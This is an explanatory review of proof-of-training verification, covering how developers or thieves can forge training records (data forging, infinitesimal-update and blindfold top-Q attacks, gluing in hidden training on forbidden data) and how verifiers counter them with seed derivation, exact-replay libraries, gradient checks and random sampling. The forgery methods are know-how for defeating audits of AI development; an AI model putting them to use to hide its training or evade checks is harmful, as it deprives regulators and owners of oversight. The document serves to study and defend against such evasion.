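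### Swapping the data and keeping the weights

Unlike a thief, a developer who has to account for its data holds a genuine training record with every checkpoint, and may only want to hide that certain data were used. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, introduced the idea of forging only the data in such a record. They were interested in cases where people use their legal right to have their data erased. The developer should then retrain the model without that data, which is expensive, but it could instead leave the model unchanged and edit the record.

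One dataset forges another, with error ε, if for every step of the recorded run it contains a batch that takes the recorded weights to within ε of the next recorded weights. To find such batches, the forger takes each step whose batch contains the unwanted example, draws many candidate batches from the rest of the data, computes a training step with each one, and keeps the candidate whose resulting weights are closest to the next checkpoint.

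This can work because a training step uses the average gradient of the batch. In a batch of 100 images, replacing one image with another whose gradient differs by 1 changes the average by only 0.01. Even if the forger has to replace the entire batch, two large random batches from the same source tend to have similar average gradients. Thudi and colleagues prove that the chance of finding an acceptable replacement approaches certainty as the batches grow. But the typical gap between two random averages shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so making it 10,000 times smaller takes batches 100 million times larger.

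Thudi and colleagues stress that they are not attacking proof-of-learning, because the original protocol was meant to stop a thief who lacks the training log. A regulated developer has that log, so their result is directly relevant to proofs of compliance.

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, used the method to contest the results of membership inference attacks, which examine a model's behaviour to judge whether a particular example was in its training data. A developer accused of training on an example could deny it by producing a forged log that omits the example. By reusing forged batches for many examples, Kong and colleagues made the search about a thousand times more efficient. They report valid forged logs for at least 98.8 percent of the training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8 percent of those in CIFAR-10.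 The method fails for unusual examples, because nothing else in the dataset has a similar gradient. This makes it less useful to a developer with something to hide, since the material that regulators worry about may be unlike the rest of the data.

Whether such a log is valid depends on the verifier's threshold, and the early papers didn't compare the errors in their forgeries with those in honest re-runs. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues made this comparison in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). They trained four small networks, the largest with 5.7 million weights, saved a checkpoint after every step, and recomputed each step ten times to measure the error in honest re-runs. Then they forged batches with the published methods.

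When every example in a batch was replaced, the forged step missed the recorded weights by at least 10,000 times the largest honest error, both with the usual 4-byte numbers and with the 2-byte float16 format. Honest errors are larger in bfloat16, a less precise 2-byte format, but the forged steps still missed by about 100 times the largest honest error. A verifier who knew the size of honest errors could easily have detected all of these forgeries.

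Replacing one example in a batch is much easier. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the forged errors ranged from about the size of the honest ones to ten times larger, while in other settings they were between ten and nearly 100,000 times the honest error. The forgery works best on examples the model has already learned well, since these have small gradients and barely affect the batch's average gradient. Early in training most gradients are large, and good replacements are hard to find. An example usually appears once per epoch, so in a run of 200 epochs the forger must replace 200 batches, including the early ones.

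This evidence favours the verifier, but only under the conditions of the experiment. The verifier needs to know how large honest errors are for the prover's hardware. In one of Suliman and colleagues' examples, a threshold based on re-runs on a single graphics card would have rejected an honest record from a different card. With longer segments, honest errors also build up between checkpoints, which makes a forged batch harder to detect. Bfloat16, where the forgeries came closest, is a common format for training large models.

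Suliman and colleagues also discuss a stricter view, which they attribute to Baluta and colleagues, that a verifier with the original seeds, software and hardware should accept no error. They confirmed that re-runs can match exactly under these conditions, and Baluta and colleagues had proved that existing methods cannot forge a batch without error. A better method might, since Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many batches can produce the same gradient if pixels and labels may take any value. But the forger needs a batch with valid pixel values and labels, and they conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for simple linear models.

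### Deriving the seed from the data

A thief who tunes data to fit invented checkpoints and a developer who looks for replacement batches both choose the data after fixing the weights. Requiring a commitment to the data doesn't prevent this by itself, because a forger can finish tuning the images and then publish their hashes. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023 to make the starting weights and the order of the data depend on the dataset. The procedure goes like this:

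1. The prover fixes the training set and commits to it with a hash.
2. It computes a random seed from that hash.
3. It feeds the seed to a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a long series of random-looking numbers, and uses them to set the starting weights and the order of the data.
4. It trains the model. Later the verifier repeats the first three steps and checks that the starting weights and the order match those in the transcript.

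Under this rule, a forger who tries Attack 2 starts by choosing a dataset, which determines the seed and the starting weights. The forger draws the line from those weights to the stolen ones, places checkpoints along it, and begins tuning the images in the fortieth batch to give tiny gradients at the fortieth point. Changing even one pixel changes the dataset's hash, and with it the seed, the starting weights and the line. The tuned image may now belong in the three-thousandth batch, where the weights are quite different, and tuning it again changes the seed again. The forger would need a dataset that happens to produce the seed it was tuned for, and with a 256-bit seed the chance of that is 1 in 2²⁵⁶ per attempt. The sorting trick also fails, because the generator now decides which random number goes to which weight.

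The rule also stops a developer from editing its log. The starting weights in the log came from the original dataset, so if the developer removes a document, the new dataset produces different starting weights and the first checkpoint no longer matches. A developer could plan ahead by deriving the seed from a harmless dataset and then secretly training on something else. But the seed would also fix which harmless batch belongs to each step, so the developer could not search for a batch with the right gradient.

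The rule doesn't stop forgeries that don't need special data. If the verifier accepts a learning rate near zero, the forger can commit to any dataset, derive the starting weights honestly and draw a line from there to the stolen model. Even with a normal learning rate, part of the line is easy to fake, because a trained model has small gradients on ordinary data it has learned well. The early part is harder to fake, because the model is still bad and every batch should move it a long way. The rule also can't reveal extra data that the developer used in segments that nobody replays.

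A prover can also try many seeds by repeatedly changing an irrelevant pixel until it gets an order of training examples it likes. A few million attempts will never produce the starting weights for a forged history, but they might put a particular example near the end of training, where it has more influence on the final model. The verifier could prevent this by contributing a random number after the prover has committed to the data and before training starts. That requires the verifier to be involved from the beginning, which is plausible for a regulator but unlikely in an ownership dispute.

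The rule also has to be in force before training begins, so it cannot help with existing models. If a developer starts from another model's weights, the seed can fix the order of the new data, but the verifier still needs a proof for the earlier model. A developer who adds data partway through training would have to commit to the addition and derive a new seed for the rest of the run.

### Does knowing the final weights make a history cheap?

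All the forgeries so far are invalid records that get past an imperfect check. Suppose that a verifier could check every step perfectly. A thief would then need a stochastic spoof, which consists of real training steps. The cheapness assumption of Fang and colleagues is that making one costs at least as much as training. For every algorithm F that takes a dataset D and final weights W_T and produces a valid proof, they require

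E[C(F(D, W_T))] ≥ E[C(P)],

where C is the cost of a proof, P is a proof from honest training that ends at W_T, and E is the average over the randomness in either process. Nobody has proved this for deep networks, whose loss has many minima, with many paths to each. For simple models whose loss has a single minimum, anyone who trains long enough ends up at the same weights, so the final weights are no evidence of who trained them.

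Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 several times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The final weights were 71.5 apart on average, although the weights of a single model have a length (the distance from zero) of only 55.5. Two vectors of that length at right angles would be 78.5 apart, so the trained models' weights pointed in largely unrelated directions, about 80 degrees apart. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the distance was 58.1 and the length 44.6.

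This is good evidence that a thief won't arrive at the stolen weights by retraining without using them, but a thief who has the weights might still be able to steer training towards them. Distance between weights also exaggerates the difference between models, because reordering the neurons within a layer changes a network's weights but not its behaviour.

In other experiments, Fang and colleagues let the forger use the stolen weights as a target. They took a model with new starting weights, trained it for one step on a single image and measured whether it had moved closer to the stolen weights. They repeated this for every image in the training set, and none brought the model closer. The result was the same for a model that had already trained for 200 epochs on labels supplied by the stolen model. Since a batch step is the average of the steps for its images, they concluded that no reordering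 of the data could bring the forger's model closer to the stolen weights.

That inference can fail because steps that each lead away from the target can average to a step toward it. Suppose the target is 1 unit east. One image moves the weights 0.1 units east and 1 unit north, and another moves them 0.1 east and 1 south. Each step alone increases the distance to about 1.35, but their average goes straight east and reduces it to 0.9. Experiments would have to show whether real gradients cancel in this way. A test of single steps would also miss a route that first leads away from the target.

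Fang and colleagues then tried synthetic data, alternating between adjusting the data to pull the model towards the stolen weights and training the model on it. When the training loss fell, the distance to the stolen weights often rose. Giving the forger control over the optimizer's internal state did not make the task easy either. The researchers believe no low-compute method exists at present, but acknowledge that progress in learning theory could produce one.

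They also show that any method of forging proofs with little computation would mostly produce proofs that honest training rarely produces, and a verifier might be able to test for that. The argument depends on the finished proof showing how much computation went into it. This makes sense if the forged history is short, since the verifier can count its steps. But if someone found a quick way to write a history of normal length, it would appear to have taken as much computation as an honest one, and counting its steps would not expose the forgery.

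### Ownership schemes built to resist forgery

Two schemes from 2025 try to make ownership proofs harder to forge without settling this question. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, a USENIX Security paper, Chang and colleagues object that earlier protocols relied on intuition about how honest and forged records differ. They define a broad class of attacks, derive mathematically how forgeries in that class differ from honest records, and base their check on the result. The scheme uses trajectory matching, a technique from dataset compression research in which a small synthetic dataset guides a model along roughly the same path as training on the full data. In their experiments it withstood the attacks that had broken its predecessors, though those protocols had also withstood every attack known to their inventors. The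 mathematical argument covers only attacks that fit the paper's definition.

*PoLO* (2025) combines a training record with watermarks. It divides training into short stretches and has the owner embed a watermark in the model during each one. Each watermark depends on a hash of the previous stretch, so the watermarks form a chain. A thief who starts from the finished weights has to invent the earlier stretches and then produce a model with a watermark derived from them, because the stolen model doesn't have one. The verifier checks the watermarks instead of replaying gradient steps, so it doesn't need the training data, and checking takes 1.5 to 10 percent of the resources that earlier methods need. Embedding the watermarks interferes somewhat with training, which the original protocol was designed to avoid.

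In *PoLO*'s tests, forging a proof took 1.1 to 4 times the resources of making an honest one. This meets the original standard for ownership disputes, but the margin at the low end is only 10 percent, and a somewhat more efficient attack would erase it.

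## Numerical noise and how close a re-run must come

Every check described so far allows some distance between the replayed weights and the recorded ones, because computers don't reliably repeat a training step exactly. A verifier can measure this noise and set the tolerance to fit it, or try to remove it and demand an exact match.

### Why the same step gives different weights

A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. The usual 4-byte format keeps about seven digits, so the discrepancies are much smaller,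 but a training step can contain billions of additions.

A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among many parallel threads, then combines their partial results. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain why the order of additions differs between types of GPU. The chips have different numbers and sizes of computing units, so software divides the work differently. They also have different amounts of fast memory, which changes when data reach each thread and so which additions happen first.

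Two runs on the same chip can differ too. Software libraries offer several algorithms for the same operation, and some fast ones let threads add their results in whatever order they finish. Users can ask for "deterministic" versions, which fix the order. With these, Srivastava and colleagues got identical results from repeated runs on one type of GPU, but the weights diverged between three different types, even with the same software and seed.

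### How far a re-run drifts

Jia and colleagues measured the drift for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. When they replayed each step separately from its recorded checkpoint, the largest drift was 0.001. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights with the same batches, the drift was 0.955. Deterministic operations reduced this to 0.569.

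A verifier who repeats the whole run therefore gets a model almost as far from the original as one from an unrelated training run. No distance threshold could separate the honest re-run from unrelated training.

The drift is also larger than independent rounding errors would explain. Such errors partly cancel, so 78,000 of them, each of size 0.001, would add up to about 0.001 × √78,000, or 0.28. The excess drift suggests that training magnifies early differences. Slightly different weights give slightly different gradients, which push the weights further apart.

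Using deterministic operations to reduce the noise slowed training considerably, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and brought no improvement for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues got smaller errors by leaving the training code unchanged and replaying one epoch at a time. The learning rate made little difference until it reached 1, when training became unstable and the error rose sharply.

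### A forgery that hardly moves

Fang and colleagues exploit a fixed threshold with what they call the infinitesimal update attack. The forger needs only the stolen weights:

1. Choose starting weights that look randomly drawn, and place checkpoints along a straight line from there to the stolen weights, with gaps much smaller than the threshold δ.
2. Declare a learning rate so close to zero that k steps of training move the weights by less than δ, whatever the gradients are.
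3. Fill in the rest of the record, including the training data, with random values.

As in Zhang and colleagues' Attack 2, which relies on tuned images, the weights barely move during the replay. The error cannot exceed the sum of two distances, and the forger controls both:

reproduction error ≤ gap to the next checkpoint + distance moved during the replay.

A line 70 units long with 6,500 checkpoints, the number for ResNet-20 when k is 12, has gaps of about 0.011 between checkpoints. Fang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.008 of the distance between independent models. For this network, that threshold is about 0.57, or fifty times the gap. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the forgery would reject honest provers, because an honest replay of a single step can miss by 0.001 of the distance between independent models, or about 0.07.

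Fang and colleagues assumed the most thorough verifier possible, one who replays every segment. The forgery still passed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its errors were far below the threshold, and on CIFAR-100 they were less than a tenth of those from Attack 2.

The forgery takes almost no computation. Fang and colleagues estimate that it needs no more than one forward pass per segment, while honest training needs about 3k, or 36 when k is 12. One forward pass is a generous upper limit, because drawing the line takes only about one operation per weight for each checkpoint. Honest training on 12 batches of 128 images takes at least 9,000 operations per weight, by the rule of 6 operations per weight for each image.

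A verifier could refuse absurdly low learning rates, but it would need to know what is normal at each stage, because many honest developers reduce the rate towards zero as training ends. Even then, a forger who has to declare a normal rate can go back to tuning images.

### Scaling the threshold to the update

Fang and colleagues suggest a threshold that shrinks with the update. Let g be the recorded update, from one checkpoint to the next, and g′ the update that the verifier obtains by replaying the segment. The segment passes only if

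‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g and α is a constant. In the forgery above, g has a length of 0.011 and g′ a length of almost zero. The threshold is therefore almost zero too, and the error of 0.011 exceeds it.

An honest prover with small updates should still pass, because a smaller learning rate shrinks the noise along with the update. Fang and colleagues tested this by training honestly with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual. With α = 1, the honest records passed in all five runs, while the infinitesimal update attack and Attack 2 both failed.

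The rule also limits the angle between the updates, which a fixed limit on distance does not. The angle matters because an update in the wrong direction can undo training, while an update of the wrong length may only slow it down. With α = 1, the difference between g and g′ is shorter than either of them, so the angle must be less than 60 degrees. With α = 0.1, it must be less than 6 degrees.

A sixty-degree limit still lets a forger alter each step a lot. A forger who knew the rule might take a real training step, then shift the result towards the stolen weights by slightly less than the length of that step. Many such shifts would satisfy the rule, and the forger might reach the stolen weights in far fewer steps than the owner took. Fang and colleagues tested the rule on existing forgeries, so their results don't show whether this would work.

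The best threshold remains unknown. Fang and colleagues prove that for any share of honest updates the verifier wants to accept, there is a smallest threshold that accepts that share. For any share of forged updates it is willing to let through, there is also a largest threshold that keeps forgeries within that limit. If the second threshold is lower than the first, no threshold meets both requirements.

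The verifier can't get the numbers from these proofs. To calculate them, it would need to know how the noise varies with the weights, the stage of training and the prover's hardware and software, and nobody has an adequate model of this. It would also need to know what forged updates look like, but forgers can change their methods once they learn the threshold.

### Recording the rounding decisions

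If honest replays matched to the last bit, the verifier could set the threshold to zero. An invented sequence of checkpoints would then fail, because each checkpoint would have to be exactly what training produces from the one before. The verifier could also compare hashes instead of whole checkpoints.

Srivastava and colleagues get exact matches by computing with more digits than the final model needs. The trainer uses 8-byte numbers and rounds to 4-byte precision after each intermediate computation, such as a layer of the network. Adding numbers in a different order changes only the last digits of the 8-byte results, and rounding usually removes the difference.

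Rounding to lower precision doesn't always remove the differences caused by adding numbers in a different order. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 4-byte numbers and rounding the sum to 2 bytes. The sum is about 23.382813, less than a millionth from the midpoint between the two nearest 2-byte numbers, so one order of addition leads to 23.375 and another to 23.390625. In training, a few such cases are enough to make two runs diverge.

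The trainer therefore keeps a log of which way it rounded. Suppose the machines round to whole numbers. The trainer computes 2.4999 and rounds down to 2, while the auditor, on a different GPU, computes 2.5001 and would round up to 3. The auditor follows the log and rounds down instead, so both get 2. But if the trainer computes 2.0001 and the auditor computes 1.9999, both values round to 2 without the log, and the auditor would get 1 by copying the trainer's "down". So the trainer records a direction only for values far enough from a whole number, and otherwise writes "ignore".

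The auditor then repeats the entire run, following the log, and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes of the resulting checkpoints. If the root of this tree differs from the trainer's, the two parties work down their trees to find the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten comparisons. A judge with little computing power can then examine just the stretch of training that led to that checkpoint.

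Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on three types of Nvidia GPU. The trainer's and auditor's weights matched exactly for every pairing of GPUs. The trainer's run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as before, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The rounding log's main drawback is its size. Even after compression, each training step adds 18 to 20 megabytes for GPT-2 and 91 to 96 megabytes for ResNet-50. Srivastava and colleagues point out that proof-of-learning would need 2.78 gigabytes per step for GPT-2, about 140 times as much, but that assumes a checkpoint at every step. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, proof-of-learning would average about 28 megabytes per step, not much more than the rounding log.

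For ResNet-50, a copy of the weights at 4 bytes each takes about 92 megabytes, so the rounding log saves no storage even compared with keeping a checkpoint at every step. The full run of 100 epochs would fill about 7 terabytes. The log is so large because it has an entry for every intermediate result, and an image network produces many of these for each weight.

Almost all of the log is unnecessary, because the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, a few in every hundred million. When the trainer rounded more coarsely, the auditor had nothing to correct. This had little effect on the model's performance, but training took longer. A trainer who could predict where two GPUs' results would differ could discard nearly all the other log entries, but nobody has a reliable way to predict this.

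The log also gives a dishonest trainer some influence over the model. If the trainer knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can choose the rounding direction wherever the auditor's result lies near a midpoint. With n such places, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ possible models. Srivastava and colleagues consider the danger small because there are few such places per step and rounding changes a model less than reordering its data does. Over a whole run, though, 25 places per step would give the ResNet-50 trainer nearly two million rounding choices. Srivastava and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could exploit this. Finding a useful combination might be impractical, since the trainer would have to continue training to see the effect of each choice.

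### Fixing the order of operations

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) prevents the noise by making every GPU add numbers in the same order. Its software library, RepOps, replaces the standard operations with reproducible ones. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum of products. RepOps lets the GPU work on many entries at once, in any order, but always adds the products within an entry in the same sequence.

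This leaves some of the GPU's parallel capacity idle, especially for small matrices. Training a Llama language model with 1 billion parameters took 67 percent longer than with the standard library on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374 percent longer on the smaller T4. DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, took 312 percent longer on the A100 and 258 percent on the T4. Arun and colleagues' GPUs had too little memory to train all the weights of their largest model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, so they fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead. This took 126 percent longer.

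RepOps works only with 4-byte numbers, because fewer chips follow a common standard for 2-byte arithmetic. Its slowdowns are relative to ordinary 4-byte training, so a developer who normally trains in bfloat16 would also lose that format's speed and memory savings.

Arun and colleagues use these exact results to settle disputes between hired trainers. A client gives the same job to at least two of them. If they return different models, a referee with little computing power finds the earliest point of disagreement:

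1. Each trainer sends hashes of a few checkpoints spread over the run. The referee finds the last one on which they agree and the next one, on which they differ.
2. The trainers repeat that stretch with more closely spaced checkpoints. They continue in this way until the stretch is a single training step.
3. Each trainer lists every operation in that step, with hashes of the numbers that went in and came out. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.
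4. If the trainers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the client's description of the model. If they disagree about the input, it traces the input to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation on which they agreed. If they disagree only about the output, it performs the operation itself.

In a run of 8,000 steps with 20 segments per round, the disputed stretch shrinks to 400 steps, then 20, then 1. The trainers repeat less than 6 percent of the run and, for the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, store a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints per round, they repeat about 1 percent but store a few terabytes. A trainer cannot change its account of the run between rounds, because each checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree over the operations that led to it.

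The referee is sure to accept the right model only if at least one trainer is honest; if all of them collude, it accepts a wrong one. The client also pays for two complete training runs, which may be reasonable for a small job but would be very expensive for a government checking a leading developer. With reproducible operations, the government could do without a second trainer by replaying selected segments and requiring an exact match, but it would still have to decide which segments to replay.

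Arun and colleagues criticise the rounding-log method because nothing guarantees that errors stay within the extra digits. They also object to the size of the logs, which they give as 18 megabytes per step for a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. The model that Srivastava and colleagues tested had only 117 million parameters, so that figure understates how much a larger model would need.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

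*OVIG* tolerates the noise but measures it differently. The provider commits to the weights at regular intervals, and some intervals are chosen at random for audit. A committee member loads the weights from the start of a chosen interval, trains to the end of it, and gets slightly different weights from the provider's. The member then computes the gradient of the same batch at both sets of weights and compares the gradients entry by entry.

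The member sorts the differences by size and compares them with limits at a series of percentiles. The difference at the 90th percentile, for instance, must not exceed the limit set for it. Because the largest differences have their own limits, this check can catch cheating that affects only a few weights, which an overall distance can hide. The owner sets the limits by tripling the largest differences seen in honest runs on different GPUs, which leaves a margin.

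Tests on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, produced few false alarms. Even before tripling, the limits rejected at most 0.433 percent of honest steps. The highest rejection rate with tripled limits was 1.1 percent, when the limits came from training on one dataset and the audit covered training on another. One recommended set-up audits 25 intervals and penalises the provider if any of them fails. At 1.1 percent per interval, an honest provider would fail about 24 percent of such audits, if failures are independent across intervals and all committee members see the same failures. The owner would therefore benefit from recalibrating the limits for each new kind of data.

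The attacks in *OVIG* included skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, computing in lower precision and altering the training inputs. The check caught every interval that contained one of these attacks. A subtler attack added a small change to each update so that the model would give chosen wrong answers. The attacker made this change as large as the check allowed and picked examples on which the model was already close to a wrong answer. The table shows how often this attack succeeded when the check was a limit on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning.

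| Steps per interval | BERT-large | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Longer intervals require a looser distance limit, which the attacker can exploit. The gradient check kept the attacker's success at 0 percent in every case.

These results apply to outsourced training, where the owner fixes the learning rate, the data and the starting weights in advance, so the provider cannot declare a learning rate near zero. In an ownership dispute or a compliance check, the prover may choose these settings, a case the tests don't cover. *OVIG* also claims to detect only "gradient-visible" deviations. A weight change that leaves the final batch's gradient the same would pass the check, and attacks on the optimizer state are outside its scope. The owner must also trust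 a majority of the committee and let its members see the training data.

Auditing 5 percent of a run in intervals of 2,000 steps, with a committee of five, added 14.3 percent to the total computation, excluding calibration. For a run of a million steps, the provider would have to store 46.5 GiB, compared with 90.6 TiB if it kept every step. According to *OVIG*, rounding logs would require storing and transmitting more than a thousand times as much data as the gradient check.

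However, these figures are for training a single matrix of 24.9 million weights in Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights. The provider stores only the weights it trains, whereas a rounding log has to cover the whole model's computation. If the provider trained all 4 billion weights, the same checkpoints would take about 8 terabytes, and more with the optimizer state. In the largest test, *OVIG* trained about 1 billion of the model's weights, and honest replays still stayed within the limits.

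### Training spread over many chips

Developers of the largest models divide, or shard, the work among thousands of chips. Some chips hold different layers or different parts of the same matrix, while others process different examples and sum their gradients over the network. This creates further sums whose order can depend on the number of chips and how they exchange results.

None of the three noise-handling schemes has a reported test on sharded training of a large model. RepOps guarantees matching results only when each party uses a single GPU. Arun and colleagues expect the same approach to work across multiple chips if all parties divide the operations and combine the results in the same way, but leave this to future work. Srivastava and colleagues also leave distributed training for later. *OVIG* compares replays on different GPUs, and its overhead figures come from a single RTX 4090.

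A verifier with fewer chips than the developer could in principle compute the shards one at a time and add the results in the developer's order. For an exact match, the developer would have to fix and record that order before training, even where adding results as they arrive would be faster.

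## Choosing which steps to re-run

A verifier has no direct evidence about the segments it doesn't replay, even when every honest replay matches the record exactly. To use less computing than the developer did, it has to replay a small part of the run and judge the rest from that. Srivastava and colleagues avoid this problem by having an auditor repeat the whole run, which doubles the computing.

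Fang and colleagues call a set of segments representative if it is certain to contain an invalid segment whenever the record contains one, so replaying the set is as good as replaying everything. The original protocol in effect treats the largest updates of each epoch as a representative set. Fang and colleagues doubt that they are one, because the verifier looks at the size of each update in isolation, and one segment's validity is evidence of another's only if the two are connected in some way. They leave open how to find a representative set smaller than the full record.

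The definition is hard to satisfy. If a record has one invalid segment with genuine training on both sides, a representative set has to include that segment. Replaying the others does not help locate it, so the verifier would have to recognise it from the record alone.

### The blindfold attack

A forger who knows the verifier's rule can apply it to a draft of the record, see which segments it selects, and make only those genuine. Jia and colleagues had already conceded that a forger could use an extreme learning rate to produce the large updates that their verifier would replay. Fang and colleagues built a complete forgery on this idea and called it the blindfold top-Q attack. The forger has the stolen weights and knows that the verifier will replay the Q largest updates of each epoch:

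1. Draw a straight line from random-looking starting weights to the stolen weights, and place one checkpoint on it for the start of each epoch.
2. From each of these checkpoints, train genuinely for k × Q steps at a high learning rate, saving the weights every k steps. This gives Q large, valid updates.
3. Fill the rest of the epoch with made-up checkpoints on a straight line from the point where the training stopped to the start of the next epoch. Each of these updates has to be smaller than any of the Q genuine ones.

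The verifier ranks the updates by size, replays the Q largest and finds them correct. Any of the others would fail a replay, but the verifier never checks them. Neither a tighter threshold nor exact replay helps, because the replayed updates are genuine.

The size condition in the third step is easy to meet. With k = 12, an epoch of ResNet-20 has about 32 segments. Suppose that Q is 5 and that all five genuine updates move the weights in the same direction. The way back is five times as long as one genuine update, but the forger can spread it over the remaining 27 segments, so each made-up update is about a fifth as long as a genuine one. The made-up updates stay smaller than the genuine ones as long as the verifier replays fewer than about half of the segments.

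Fang and colleagues give the cost of the forgery, per step of the forged record, as

3kQ / s + 1 forward passes,

where s is the number of steps in an epoch. The first term covers the genuine training, which takes 3 forward passes' worth of computing for each of k × Q steps. The 1 is a generous allowance for drawing the lines. With k = 12, Q = 5 and s = 390, the cost is about 1.5 forward passes per step, half of the 3 that honest training takes.

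Leaving aside the allowance for the lines, the forger does 15 percent of the honest training, the same share that the verifier replays, because the forger trains only the steps that the verifier will check. If the verifier doubles Q, both do twice as much work. To make this forgery take as much work as honest training, the verifier would have to replay the entire run.

Fang and colleagues tried the attack with Q = 5 on the networks that Jia and colleagues had used. The verifier always selected the five prepared updates. It would have caught the forgery by replaying a sixth, so keeping Q secret might help. But the forger can prepare a few spare updates with little extra work, and a court or regulator that applied the same rule to many developers would find it hard to keep Q secret.

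### Drawing the sample after the prover commits

In the safer procedure, the prover first commits to every checkpoint and batch, for instance by publishing the root of a Merkle tree. Someone then draws segments at random, so a forger cannot know before committing which ones will be checked. The prover reveals the checkpoints and data for those segments, and the verifier replays them.

The prover must have no influence on the draw. If the random seed were only a hash of the record, a forger could try many seeds until the draw missed every false segment. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a design for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, combines the hash with a value from a public beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. The design uses the first number published after the auditor has acknowledged the finished record. The prover then cannot influence the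 draw unless it can submit several records and keep the one with the most favorable draw.

A public beacon also lets people who look at the audit later work out for themselves which segments the auditor had to replay. *SEDULity* criticises an earlier blockchain scheme in which the prover and verifier exchange several rounds of messages, because anyone who arrives later has to trust the verifier's decision.

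The chance of catching a cheater follows from counting. Suppose that the record has N segments, that F of them are false, and that the verifier replays n different segments. The first draw misses the false segments with probability (N − F) / N. One genuine segment is then out of the pool, so the second draw misses with probability (N − F − 1) / (N − 1), and so on. The chance that at least one draw hits is

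P = 1 − (N − F)/N × (N − F − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − F − n + 1)/(N − n + 1).

When the sample is a small part of the record, the chance that it includes at least one false segment is close to 1 − (1 − F/N)ⁿ. With 10,000 segments (N), 100 of them false (F), and 300 replays (n), the approximation gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The table gives results for other numbers of false segments.

| False segments among 10,000 | Chance that 300 replays catch one | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
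|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 29 |

In the approximation, the chance that a given number of replays catches a cheat depends only on the share of false segments. A provider who skips a tenth of the work has a 95 percent chance of being caught by 29 replays, whether the record has 10,000 segments or 10 million. Sampling for widespread cheating therefore takes a smaller fraction of the training compute as runs get longer.

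The formula holds only if replaying a false segment always exposes it. If a loose threshold let half of the false segments pass, the 300 replays would catch the cheater with 100 false segments only 78 percent of the time.

### One false join

A cheater with a single false segment is much harder to catch. The formula then reduces to n / N, so the chance of detection equals the share of the run that the verifier replays, whatever the segment length. Under *OVIG*, an audit of 5 percent of the intervals would miss a single tampered interval 19 times out of 20, however good the gradient check is.

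A cheater may need only one false segment. Suppose a developer trains on permitted data for 5,000 segments, trains for weeks on forbidden data, and then returns to the permitted data for the rest of the run. It submits the checkpoints from before and after the detour and claims that one ordinary segment connects them. Joining two genuine stretches like this is called gluing. Every other segment replays bit for bit, and a verifier who replays 300 of the run's 10,000 segments misses the false one 97 percent of the time. Deriving the seed from the declared data doesn't prevent gluing, because the developer can follow the prescribed batch order both before and after the detour.

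A verifier may be able to detect a forged record by the size of its updates. A thief who attaches a short training run to a stolen ResNet-20 has to bridge the distance of about 71 between independently trained copies. If the verifier rejected any record with an update longer than 1, the thief would have to spread the jump over at least 71 of the record's 6,500 segments, and 300 random replays would include at least one of them about 97 percent of the time. So a limit on the size of updates and a random sample work much better together than either does alone. The limit of 1 is only an illustration, and a real verifier would have to find out how long honest updates are at each stage of training.

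A limit on how far the weights can move in one segment is less useful against a developer who hides a short period of training on extra data. The checkpoints before and after the hidden training belong to the same run, and the weights may move no further between them than in an ordinary segment. To catch this, the verifier needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment, such as a test of what the model has memorized from its most recent data.

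### Steering the sample towards suspicious steps

Xia and colleagues try to make each replay more informative by using statistics that developers already log. At every step, the provider reports the loss and the size of the update. The auditor scores each step by how far its change in loss and its update size are from the run's medians, then ranks the steps by score. The auditor draws about four-fifths of the sample from the top 15 percent of the ranking and the rest at random from the remaining steps. The scores only guide the sampling, and a step fails only if its replay does not match the record.

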